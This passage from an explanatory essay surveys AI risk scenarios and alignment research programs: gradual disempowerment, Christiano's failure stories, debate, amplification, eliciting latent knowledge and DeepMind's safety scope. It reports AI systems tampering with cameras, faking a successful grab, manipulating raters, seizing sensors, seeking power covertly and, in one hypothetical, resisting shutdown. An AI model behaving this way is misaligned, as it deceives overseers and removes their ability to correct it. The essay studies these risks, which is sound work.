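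Davidson would also leave most of the work until later, because a slow problem gives people time to understand it and better AI will help them respond. Like Shulman in 2019, he thought mild misalignment was probably unstable, since people would set millions of AI systems to work on removing it. He also doubted that handing decisions to aligned AI is bad in itself, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

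Kulveit sees leaving the problem to future AI as another way of avoiding it, because companies and governments will choose what that AI is for. Waiting makes sense only if people who later want to change course still have the power to do so, and gradual disempowerment means losing that power. But Kulveit accepts that the gradual story matters most if a faster loss of control does not come first.

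*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two gradual scenarios, one of them from Kulveit and colleagues, and objects that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The third step does need AI to become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If progress stalled while people still did a tenth of essential work, those workers could have a great deal of leverage, as power station engineers and dockers sometimes have now. After the advances of 2026, a long stall looks less likely than it did when the Kulveit paper came out, but society could also interrupt progress deliberately.

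### Reliance in practice and in models

Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on a related study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values, which they call situational disempowerment. They mostly measured the potential for it, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

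Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users had the assistant write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and decide how many hours to wait before sending it. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

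Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. A model of the kind used to score answers in Anthropic-style training also sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer, even though it was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. These results fit Davidson's picture of a market that rewards flattery. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possible reason is that different people may have started leaving feedback.

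The study does not measure the loss of influence over economies and states, which it describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive, but it does suggest a link to that loss. People will compete with other people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If the teams using assistants win because they are faster, while their work reflects the users' values less and less, the economy could drift away from human values even with a person nominally in charge of every task.

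Losing a skill does not necessarily disempower people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which lost skill can be very slow to recover. In the model, human skill holds up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale and then collapses, after which recovery takes longer than institutions can plan for. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves most of their skill in the model. As evidence that skills fade, the paper cites endoscopists who used AI assistance for 12 weeks and then detected 21 percent fewer precancerous growths without it. The sharp threshold, however, comes from the model. A society could also lose many skills and still control the machines that replaced them.

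*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) is the closest formal treatment of the disempowerment argument. It concerns an AI that can only give advice, which a person is always free to ignore. In the opening example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver has the same goals but can no longer find the way alone.

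In the model, ε is the share of the person's behavior that follows the advice. It changes with each exchange:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, a person who starts fully independent follows the advice about 38 percent of the time after 10 exchanges and 80 percent after 50. Reliance levels off at η/(η + δ), or 83 percent.

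Oberman measures a person's power by what they can secure whatever their adviser says, which is close to Ngo's emphasis on the worst case. In the simplest version of the model, someone who follows advice 80 percent of the time can guarantee only 20 percent of the value they could achieve alone. They may do very well with a good adviser and not notice that they can no longer guarantee the rest until the advice turns bad.

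The adviser in the model seeks approval, and people who rely on it approve of it more. In one example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points now and raises it by 0.01 in each later exchange. If the adviser discounts the future by 5 percent per exchange, it needs 15 later exchanges to make up the loss. The best policy is therefore to answer as helpfully as possible in a 15-exchange conversation, but to start by building reliance in a 16-exchange one. Such an adviser is pursuing a proxy and is not loyal in the sense that Davidson's objection requires. But even if the driver's assistant were perfectly loyal, the driver would still forget the way.

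Oberman presents the model as a formal version of the core loop in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the model's guarantees cover only one person and one adviser. A fixed limit on reliance would protect much of what the person can still secure. For a whole society, some institution would have to set that limit and keep to it, and the people running the institution would also be using AI advisers.

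## Why the research programs centered on one overseer

Christiano's failure stories take place across whole economies, but in his technical work from the same years, one person usually trains one AI system. He helped write two such proposals in 2018, before *What failure looks like*, and a third in December 2021, eight months after the story about factories and sensors. People cannot reliably reward work they cannot judge, and all three proposals address this difficulty, which also drives the stories.

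### One expert and copies of one model

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei considered tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. People might be able to judge the results after several years, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that delayed. Developers often use a short-term proxy instead, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system that maximizes this proxy may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues warned that at large scales this could lead to "systemic crashes". The central worry of Part I had already appeared in this paper about training a single system.

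Their method, iterated amplification, lets a human expert, H, call on copies of the system in training, X. Suppose someone asks H whether residents of the invented city are safer than they were last year. H cannot tell, but she can ask whether hospitals treated fewer assaults, whether they changed how they count them, and whether people are still willing to complain. Copies of X answer these smaller questions, and H combines the answers. Four processes run at the same time:

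1. H answers questions with help from X, and the program records each subquestion and each final answer.
2. Another model, H′, learns to imitate these decisions, so that H does not have to work through every example.
3. H′ and copies of X answer a large number of further questions.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H does all the useful work. X then learns to answer easy questions, which helps H answer slightly harder ones, and X learns to answer those too. If every question splits into five and this continues for four levels, one answer depends on 625 small ones. In the best case, X ends up behaving like an enormous team of copies of H.

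Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program replaced H. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. X needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiments do not show whether people can break up messy real questions this way.

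Amplification uses many copies of a model, but they all work toward one expert's idea of a good answer. The method does not cover cases where a second expert wants something different.

### Two models and one judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) has two AI systems debate each other. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning.

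In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on vacation. One AI system, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that both systems consider decisive, not everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers said people would have to test this claim in each setting.

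They supported the claim with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge working quickly and alone can answer only fairly easy questions. If one system supplies an answer, the same judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check. If two perfect players debate for long enough, the judge can settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

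For example, suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. If she says 97 and 73, Bob points to the lower half, where the true figure is 95. Alice has to divide that half in the same way, and after about ten divisions they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge can check that without being able to count the primes below 1,000.

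Irving and colleagues' first experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. When the classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. Later evidence from human judges shows smaller gains. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 percent, based on their prior beliefs, to 57.6 percent. Listening to a single expert argue for one answer did not help them significantly. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

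When weaker language models were the judges, no method of combining their judgments helped significantly, even with more judges. This matters for Christiano's 2021 story, in which AI systems do most of the auditing of other AI systems. Human judges have weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage in debates with known answers, and notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it.

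In debate, the trainer sets AI systems against each other so that each gains by exposing the other's errors. No one arranges the competition this way in Christiano's stories, and two rival marketing systems have little to gain from explaining to people how the sensors might fail.

### One vault and one camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the vault's complicated defenses, so the system chooses what to do in three steps:

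1. A predictor takes in the camera's view and a possible series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show.
2. People rate some of the forecasts, and a model learns to predict their ratings.
3. The system searches through many possible series of actions and carries out one whose forecast looks good.

Stopping a thief, replacing the diamond with a fake, and tampering with the camera all produce footage that looks good. But a predictor that correctly forecasts the misleading footage must, in some sense, contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues want to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions about whether the diamond is still there.

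People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer, but two different reporters would get all of these cases right. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's information into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when an honest answer matters. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the human simulator will score better because it reproduces their mistakes.

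Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation where it could produce the human simulator. For example, the builder might have one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, then use that person's knowledge as the correct answer. The breaker replies that the reporter could learn to simulate a more careful human, who would catch every trick a person could invent but still miss tricks that depend on physics nobody understands.

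The builder can then use amplification or debate to improve people's understanding. Christiano and colleagues argue that this may not be enough even if both methods work perfectly. Training might discover facts about the world with much less computation than any process that explains them to people. Training an assistant to teach people everything the vault's system has learned could then take far more computation than training the system itself.

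The vault example has the same sensor problem as the 2021 story but leaves out the investment boom, the treaties and the rival countries. Christiano and colleagues think adding sensors, the remedy people try in that story, is sensible, but they do not want to rely on it. It may fail against very sophisticated plans, and they think it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system. An honest reporter would explain to the owner that the picture is false, as no auditor ever does for the factory owners in the story.

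In the simplified case, the vault's predictor foresees the whole plan, so one honest answer is enough. In an economy, though, one company's system might build a faulty sensor while another company's system takes over the data center, and neither might be able to predict the combined result. Honest reporters on every machine would still help a great deal, especially since the machines in Christiano's story build in the flaws deliberately, but somebody would also have to put their answers together.

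Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the problem could be solved in the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year. A later description of his organization's approach, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, still uses an example with one diamond, one vault and one predictive model, though now with several cameras.

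Ngo, Chan and Mindermann made the same simplification in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024). They assume that developers build AGI by training "a single large foundation model" (a general model that can be adapted to many tasks) and then improving it with human feedback. They also give a small real example of the vault problem. In earlier work, researchers trained a system to grab a ball with a simulated claw, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab.

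Ngo and colleagues also describe how punishing bad behavior can reward subtler bad behavior, the process that makes Christiano's 2021 story end badly. They mention that illegal trading by an AI system could destabilize markets and that companies may use many copies of a model across the economy, but they do not analyze how such systems would interact. They say they follow one specific story of AGI development in order to avoid vagueness, which fits Ngo's earlier complaint that Part II was too vague about how its many systems would behave.

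### Reasons given at the time

Christiano gave one reason when he defined intent alignment, before he published any of the stories. He set other problems aside as less urgent. That view justifies working on one subproblem, and someone can hold it while still believing that many other things could go wrong. Christiano and Critch later disagreed, in part, about whether the other problems are less urgent.

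His reading of the 2021 story gives another reason. If every machine in it is misaligned, researchers do not have to solve a separate problem for each of a million machines. A training method that produced an honest auditor for one factory could produce honest auditors for all of them. But most developers would have to use the method for it to protect people, and a company might not use it if it were expensive and competitors were not using it.

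The research programs account for rival companies and countries only by limiting how much more expensive a safe system can be than an unsafe one. Christiano and colleagues accept a solution to the vault problem only if the honest system takes about as much computation to train and run as the unaligned one. Irving and colleagues likewise wanted safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones. When Christiano described his research method in 2021, he wrote that it really matters whether alignment makes training 1.01 times or 101 times as expensive.

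Some developers might build unaligned systems anyway. Christiano considered this case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), posted six months after *What failure looks like*. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

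Applied to AI, the assumption is that people with aligned systems can copy whatever an unaligned system would do to gain influence over the long-term future. If people and their aligned systems start with 90 percent of the world's resources and use them as skillfully as unaligned systems use theirs, they should end up with roughly 90 percent of the influence. People would need most systems to be aligned, but they wouldn't need to eliminate every unaligned one.

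Christiano's post lists ways the assumption could fail. In the comments he suggested adding that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". He also accepted that unaligned systems might gain a one-time advantage if they cared more about the distant future than people do. Christiano and colleagues later made further conditions explicit. An aligned system must be as capable as its unaligned rivals, and it must be fairly easy to keep people safe while the system gathers influence for them.

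Wei Dai objected that copying a rival's strategy conflicts with obeying a human. Dai argued that people make mistakes and think in the short term, so a system that respects their wishes will do worse than one that plans freely. Christiano replied that by short-term preferences he meant something closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to an instruction such as starting a car company, and that the user would remain in control. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower tasks, such as scheduling an appointment. Christiano answered that those descriptions applied to a step in training, and that the finished system would learn from something much more capable than its user.

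Dai then asked what would happen if such a system judged, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. It might resist when the user tried to turn it off. Christiano thought that even "remaining in control" has to mean what the user would understand by it on reflection. This approach relies heavily on the system's judgment of one person, and the assumption that aligned systems can compete depends on that judgment being good.

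The strategy-stealing assumption also concerns shares of influence, so it has limited bearing on the failures Critch had in mind. Suppose two countries with aligned AI each hold half of a world worth 100 units, and a war between them destroys 60. Each may have copied the other's strategy perfectly and still hold half, but that half is now worth 20. Keeping one's share also doesn't help a person who started with almost nothing, such as a worker who lived on wages before machines replaced them.

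Christiano's account of his research method gives a more practical reason for small examples. He alternated between thinking of a training method and thinking of a plausible story in which it leads to an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story was enough to reject the method. This let him go through many ideas without waiting for experiments, and he hoped to find methods that would work however capable AI became. In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell such a story.

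This favors the simplest case in which a method fails. If the owner of one vault cannot get an honest answer from one system, adding a thousand vaults will not help. But success with one vault does not show that a thousand owners with conflicting interests will be safe. Christiano's procedure also excluded some stories about competition. If he ran out of ideas, he was willing to adopt an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible, such as the strategy-stealing assumption, and discard stories that violated it.

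In the comments on his 2021 story, Christiano said he hoped human society would be free to "grow up", safe and in control of enough resources to carry out whatever it later decided was right. He expected most people to prefer this to building an AI that would reach the right conclusions about everything, so he focused on how people might try and fail to build a system that protected their freedom to decide. Christiano and colleagues give the vault a similar role. If AI can keep people safe and honestly tell them so, they can leave the hardest questions about values to their wiser future selves.

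Others argued that coordination could wait as well. Vanessa Kosoy expected aligned systems to design more cooperative successors, and thought it plausible that solving single-single alignment would be enough. Carl Shulman agreed that smart aligned systems could do the technical research on cooperation, but he thought the more important coordination problems would arise between people while they were still developing AI. His view therefore supports working on policy now.

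### Critch's case for different priorities

In June 2020, nine months before the Production Web, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, set out a research agenda with a larger scope. David Krueger later helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They divided the problem by how many people or groups delegate work and how many AI systems receive it. The examples in this table use the invented city:

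| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or unified group** | Single/single: the police chief uses one system to assign officers. | Single/multi: the mayor runs separate systems for police, hospitals and water. |
| **Several people or groups** | Multi/single: residents with different priorities share one planning system. | Multi/multi: rival cities and companies each use systems of their own. |

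The vault belongs in the top left corner. Amplification and debate use more than one copy of a model but still have one judge, so they belong in the top row. The failure stories mostly belong in the bottom right.

Critch and Krueger question whether single/single delegation is an adequate model, but their agenda still has a long chapter on it. The chapter covers how one person can understand, instruct and control one AI system, including models of human thinking and AI help with deliberation. For several people and several systems, one of their topics is "human-compatible equilibria", which roughly means stable outcomes among many actors that are acceptable to people.

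Critch argued for shifting effort mainly because he expected companies to pay for single-system alignment whether or not anyone was worried about extinction. Companies want their products to do what they ask. He wrote that he would change his mind if "trillion-dollar tech companies" stopped trying. He wanted to promote areas including reinforcement learning with many agents, methods of combining people's preferences, fairness and transparency. He did not consider these areas new, and he would not have called any of them alignment.

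Critch also had the impression, not based on a count of publications, that two groups of researchers had little contact. Specialists in multi-agent systems already thought implicitly about processes like the Production Web, while researchers concerned about extinction were only beginning to learn from them. He suspected that the second group would continue to neglect multi/multi problems for at least another three to five years, partly because Christiano was skeptical of most of the work Critch proposed. Hammond and colleagues still described a similar neglect in 2025, which fits the prediction, although they, like Critch, were arguing for more multi-agent research.

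A reader who reviewed Critch's post offered a cultural explanation, that people with the "rationalist mindset" common on the forum easily miss dangers that do not involve an agent taking over the world. Eric Drexler, who writes about AI as a collection of services, had already made a similar point, but the reviewer found his work unreadable and thought that was why most people had ignored it. Both explanations come from people who wanted different priorities, and neither explains Christiano's choices very well, since he wrote about failures without a single takeover and gave technical reasons for studying one system.

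### Where one more researcher would help most

Critch thought a new researcher as able as Christiano would do better to choose problems involving many systems and many people, because those problems will greatly affect what companies and governments want their AI systems to do. He had in mind people choosing a field, such as researchers who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He told Christiano more than once that he did not want him to stop working on alignment.

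Christiano replied that in Critch's own story, the large companies try and fail to make their systems do what they want. That weakens the claim that company money will solve the problem. A company might pay for an assistant that customers like but spend very little on making sure a much more capable system is honest when nobody can check it.

Whether one more person would help more in alignment or in bargaining can depend on which alignment researchers are counted, as an invented example shows. Suppose single-system failures make up 80 percent of the risk and bargaining failures the other 20 percent. Suppose also that progress slows as a field grows, so that one more person adds a benefit proportional to the field's share of the risk divided by its current size. With 1,000 people working on alignment and 50 on bargaining, the new person adds 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008, to alignment and 0.2/50,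 or 0.004, to bargaining, which is five times as much. But if only 40 of the 1,000 are working on methods that could still succeed with very capable systems, and only those 40 are counted, the alignment figure becomes 0.8/40, or 0.02, which is five times the bargaining figure.

The calculation assumes that effort is equally productive in both fields, which Christiano doubted. He thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so improving how existing people and institutions cooperate seemed more valuable to him than most research on multi-agent learning. He also thought that better cooperation helps people deal with problems but speeds up the activity that causes many future ones. He considered this trade-off better than that of giving people bigger brains, but worse than that of making their beliefs more accurate.

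Critch agreed that coordination between people matters, but thought Christiano underestimated how much technical ideas could improve it. His example was blockchain contracts, which let parties make commitments that others can inspect. He thought blockchains had already changed how some people cooperate, though he did not expect them to save the world.

They also disagreed about whether alignment research might bring danger closer. Critch had argued earlier that reliability largely determines when companies deploy a technology, which suggests that they would deploy more reliable AI sooner. Christiano found this hard to reconcile with the Production Web, where companies adopt less reliably aligned systems because those systems are more capable. Critch answered that companies wait only until a system is reliable enough for their own purposes, which may not be enough to protect humanity. They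 left the question open, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what people know about companies' plans.

Christiano took Critch's posts as an appeal to junior researchers and hoped that seeing both sides would help them decide. Critch agreed that this was the purpose.

### What current programs cover

Researchers have continued to study how people can oversee AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem now called scalable oversight. When the post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* appeared, it said this problem had "not really" arrived. People could still understand what a model was doing by reading its transcripts, though help from another model could be useful when the transcripts were long.

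Anthropic contrasts the measurable failures that its AI agents learned to reduce with "hard-to-supervise" tasks, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where an automated researcher could make errors that people fail to notice. People would therefore still find it risky to hand the vault problem over to AI, and automation most speeds up work on single models with clear scores.

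Google DeepMind has explained its choice of scope in more detail. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide severe dangers into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
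- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

The research programs concentrate on misuse and misalignment. Their first defense against misalignment is to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge its work. Their second is to treat the model like an employee who might be disloyal by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Both defenses begin with one developer and the system it controls.

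Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out because there are many kinds, each often needs its own solution, and solutions often require new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. These reasons concern what a company can do and do not imply that the risks are small. They warn that competition could produce a race to the bottom on safety, and say that technical solutions are "only half of the picture". They also argue that alignment methods can help governments, since a regulator can require models to meet a loosely worded standard only if developers know how to train them to do so.

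The exclusion was well informed, since Rohin Shah had spent years commenting on the failure stories and Allan Dafoe, another of the paper's contributors, had co-written the 2019 essay that distinguished structural risk from accidents and misuse. The paper classes most failures of multi/multi alignment, in Critch and Krueger's sense, as structural risks. *Distributional AGI Safety*, published the same year by other researchers at the company, proposed ways to make large groups of AI agents safe, so the company did not ignore the subject, although this plan left it out.

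The paper's definition of structural risk covers harm that changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls" would not have prevented. Even Christiano's 2021 story meets that definition, because an honest auditor in one factory would not have stopped machines elsewhere from seizing the sensors. Yet Christiano believed that aligning all the machines would have prevented the disaster. A company that can align only its own systems may reasonably call such a failure structural, but a researcher looking for a method that every company could use has reason to call it an alignment failure.

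## Comparing the stories: how far they describe structural failure

A story with millions of AI systems can still be about what goes wrong inside each one, rather than about structural failure. The AI governance researcher Sam Clarke asked what would have gone wrong if people solved intent alignment at a competitive cost and a catastrophe happened anyway. His question separates the two kinds of failure, and the table compares the five stories on it and four other questions.

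| | Part I (2019) | Part II (2019) | 2021 story | Production Web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there many AI systems? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does interaction cause part of the harm? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would the harm remain if every system were intent-aligned? | Partly | Mostly no | Mostly no | Disputed | Yes, for most people |
| Is the mechanism precise enough to model? | The failing proxy is, but not the resistance to reform | Selection in training is, but not the collapse | Single cheats are, but not the seizure of the sensors | The growth race is, but not the takeover of a company from within | One person's reliance is, but not a society's |
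| Does the author propose changing the structure? | No | In passing | Yes, but puts alignment first | Yes | Yes |

### The entries open to dispute

One way to judge the role of interaction in each story is to imagine the same systems running without affecting one another. In Part II, a bank's system might still misbehave, but its failure would not push the army's system into unfamiliar conditions, and people could rely on the other systems while they recovered. In the 2021 story, a factory might still fake its earnings, but an auditor outside the chain could catch it. Part I is rated only "partly" because a police department that hides crime harms its city whatever other systems do. In gradual disempowerment, the interaction is mainly between institutions, such as employers and the state.

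The answers about alignment are harder to defend. The answer for Part I is mixed because alignment would remove the deceitful advisers but perhaps not the captured regulators. The answer for Part II is "mostly no" because brittle systems could still fail together.

Whether the Production Web describes a structural failure depends on the version. Christiano's diagnosis of misalignment fits the story as Critch published it, in which companies maximize production for its own sake, but it fits less well with Critch's later account of the canceled board meetings. If the executive is honest and does as the board says, it is hard to see what better alignment would add. Gradual disempowerment does describe a structural failure for people who live on wages. Davidson's objection, that owners and officials would keep their power, applies to a much smaller group.

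A mechanism is precise enough to model if it has defined quantities and a condition under which the failure would not happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem provides both for a proxy, Price's equation for a trait that spreads in training, and Oberman's model for a person who relies on an adviser. In the 2021 story, a patch works as long as the expected penalty for a lie exceeds the reward. The calculation about savers gives conditions under which caring about people costs a company's owners little.

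The stories are least precise about the stages where the number of systems matters most, because each of these models covers only one system, person or owner at a time. They leave out millions of systems blocking a reform, or a failure spreading from a bank to an army. Christiano's comparison with a coup comes closest, because each system's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, but he doesn't specify how much one defection would change the others' expectations.

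The remedies in the last row are weak evidence about the cause of a failure, since people tend to propose what they know how to work on. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano found it hard to see how unaided people could withstand the collapse in Part II without a large effort to depend less on brittle machines, which he thought might be very expensive. That would be a structural change, but he gave it one sentence. His remedies for the 2021 story included a world government, Critch wanted gentler competition, and Kulveit and colleagues call for new governance as well as technical research.

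### Whether structure is a cause or only the setting

Christiano's stories can be read as models of structure because their plots would not work without it. Early in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, American defense officials prioritize keeping pace with China's boom because falling even a few years behind could make the United States irrelevant. Without that rivalry, people could leave the new factories idle while they still understood enough to do so. If they had independent auditors, they would discover the later frauds as they discovered the earlier ones. If they could still correct mistakes, the story would be a series of accidents followed by repairs.

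Christiano also thought the plot did not depend much on how the machines work. He wrote that they could use more planning or less, or even almost no learning, and still run into similar problems. This resembles Critch's claim that some processes reach the same result no matter who carries out the steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept and commented on the forum as tkgilbert, explained that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular agents do. The owners, auditors, regulators and rival states in Christiano's story are roles of this kind, so replacing one factory with another would not change the outcome.

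The opposite reading starts from Christiano's statement that essentially the same problems would occur inside one AI lab if progress were fast enough. On this reading, markets, regulators and rival armies cannot be the basic cause of the failure, because it can happen without them. In his later talk to researchers, Christiano contrasted one AI scheming against a human world with the more complicated world he thought more likely. But he did not think it inherently bad if only AI systems understood some things, and he called this "mostly just important for understanding the context" of a takeover.

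Gilbert's explanation can support this reading too. To understand a many-system failure, Gilbert would ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. These differences barely matter in Christiano's 2021 story. In some industries people work around outdated rules, in others corruption is endemic, and in others regulators adopt whatever AI-assisted lobbyists recommend, but all of them end the same way because every machine works to make things look good.

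Both readings rely on imagining what would happen if one condition were removed, and in each case the result seems to support the reading. This is because, as Rohin Shah points out about the two 2021 stories, much better alignment or much better coordination would make either disaster unlikely. Each condition can therefore look like the whole cause, even though the failure needs both.

If a catastrophe requires both misaligned AI and a failure to coordinate, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the blame belongs to structure. Suppose that, out of 100 possible futures, AI systems are misaligned in 40, countries and companies fail to coordinate in 50, and both happen in 20. Those 20 futures end in catastrophe. Solving either alignment or coordination would prevent all 20, so adding up what each would prevent gives 40, twice the number of catastrophes.

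In the gradual disempowerment story, failed coordination can be enough by itself to cause a bad ending, which changes the numbers. Suppose that a fifth of the 30 futures with aligned systems and failed coordination also end badly. That adds 6 bad endings, for a total of 26. Solving coordination would still prevent all of them. Solving alignment would leave 50 futures with aligned systems and failed coordination, and 10 of those would still end badly.

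By this standard, rivalry and automated auditing are real causes in the 2021 story, not just its setting. But a model of structural failure in the strict sense would have to show them causing a disaster among aligned systems, and the story does not. Part I comes a little closer, because some of its companies may be serving their owners faithfully at everyone else's expense, but Christiano did not develop that possibility.

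### How other researchers sorted the stories

In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021), Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios, including both parts of Christiano's 2019 post, his 2021 story, and slow and fast versions of the Production Web. They distinguished the scenarios mainly by whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what misaligned goals the systems pursue. They classed Part I, the 2021 story and the Production Web as outer alignment failures and Part II as an inner alignment failure. Their definition of takeover requires AI systems with undesirable goals to make the most consequential decisions, so it would exclude a world in which loyal systems serve a few owners.

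Clarke and Martin arranged these four slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. They compared a training objective to a "sensory window" of human feedback and figures such as unemployment and approval ratings. Training favors systems that make the view through this window look good. They thought the window in Part I was large and well defined, so systems would have difficulty killing everyone without the deaths showing up in it. They gave roughly even odds that some people would be left alone. They thought the view in the 2021 story would be easier to fake. The Production Web's window shows little besides output, so they thought extinction was the only likely outcome in that story.

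In this scheme, training with a narrower window penalizes fewer kinds of accident, so people should see more accidents, or worse ones, before the end. Competition then has to be stronger to explain why people carry on despite them. Clarke and Martin noted that some of the stories must assume stronger pressure to deploy AI than any in the past.

Clarke and Martin's ranking of Christiano's two stories is doubtful. People in the 2021 story back up each camera with a hundred others, whereas the police in Part I try to improve complaint figures and residents' reported sense of security. The window in the 2021 story looks larger. Clarke and Martin warned that they were interpreting other people's scenarios and could be wrong.

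In November 2022, members of DeepMind's AGI safety team published *Clarifying AI X-risk* alongside a review of ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. They sorted the accounts by technical cause and by the path to catastrophe. The technical causes were specification gaming, in which training rewards outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would not choose, and goal misgeneralization, in which a competent system pursues the wrong goal. The paths were a misaligned system seeking power and the interaction of multiple systems.

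In eight of the ten accounts, including Part II, the risk came from power-seeking. Only in Part I and the Production Web did it come from interaction between systems. The DeepMind researchers expected many systems in every realistic case, so they classified an account under interaction only if the risk came from complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and cannot easily stop or replace.

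Putting Part I in this group is debatable. The grouping fits Christiano's description of millions of systems opposing reform, but he later wrote that misaligned power-seeking was the main way the problem became permanent. By that account, Part I would belong in the other group, and the Production Web would be the only account of failure through interaction.

Neither classification closely examines interaction between systems. Clarke and Martin listed cooperation and conflict between systems as a variable but did not analyze its effects. The DeepMind researchers wrote that they "haven't analyzed the multiple-systems case very much", and they found no account that combined failure through interaction with goal misgeneralization. They had also chosen popular accounts in which the main source of risk is technical, and left out those that depend on people's poor decisions about using AI. That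 choice partly explains why only two of the ten accounts involved failure through interaction.

The DeepMind group agreed on its own most likely path, in which a model trained with human feedback learns the wrong goal, seeks power and hides this from its developers. A commenter thought Part I needed fewer assumptions than this, because human feedback already rewards answers that fool the person giving it. Once AI does most profitable work, systems that gain power by deceiving people will tend to earn more, and the economy will favor them as it favors profitable companies, whether or not any system intends to seize power. In this version of Part I, the market does some of the selecting that Christiano attributed to training. This strengthens the structural reading, because a developer who trained an honest system could still lose business to one who did not.

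### How likely researchers thought the stories were

In August 2020, before the 2021 stories appeared, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 responses (56 percent). Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which describes the then-unpublished full paper, reports a median estimate of about 10 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Answers ranged from 0.1 to 100 percent. The respondents had already chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so the median does not represent the views of AI researchers in general.

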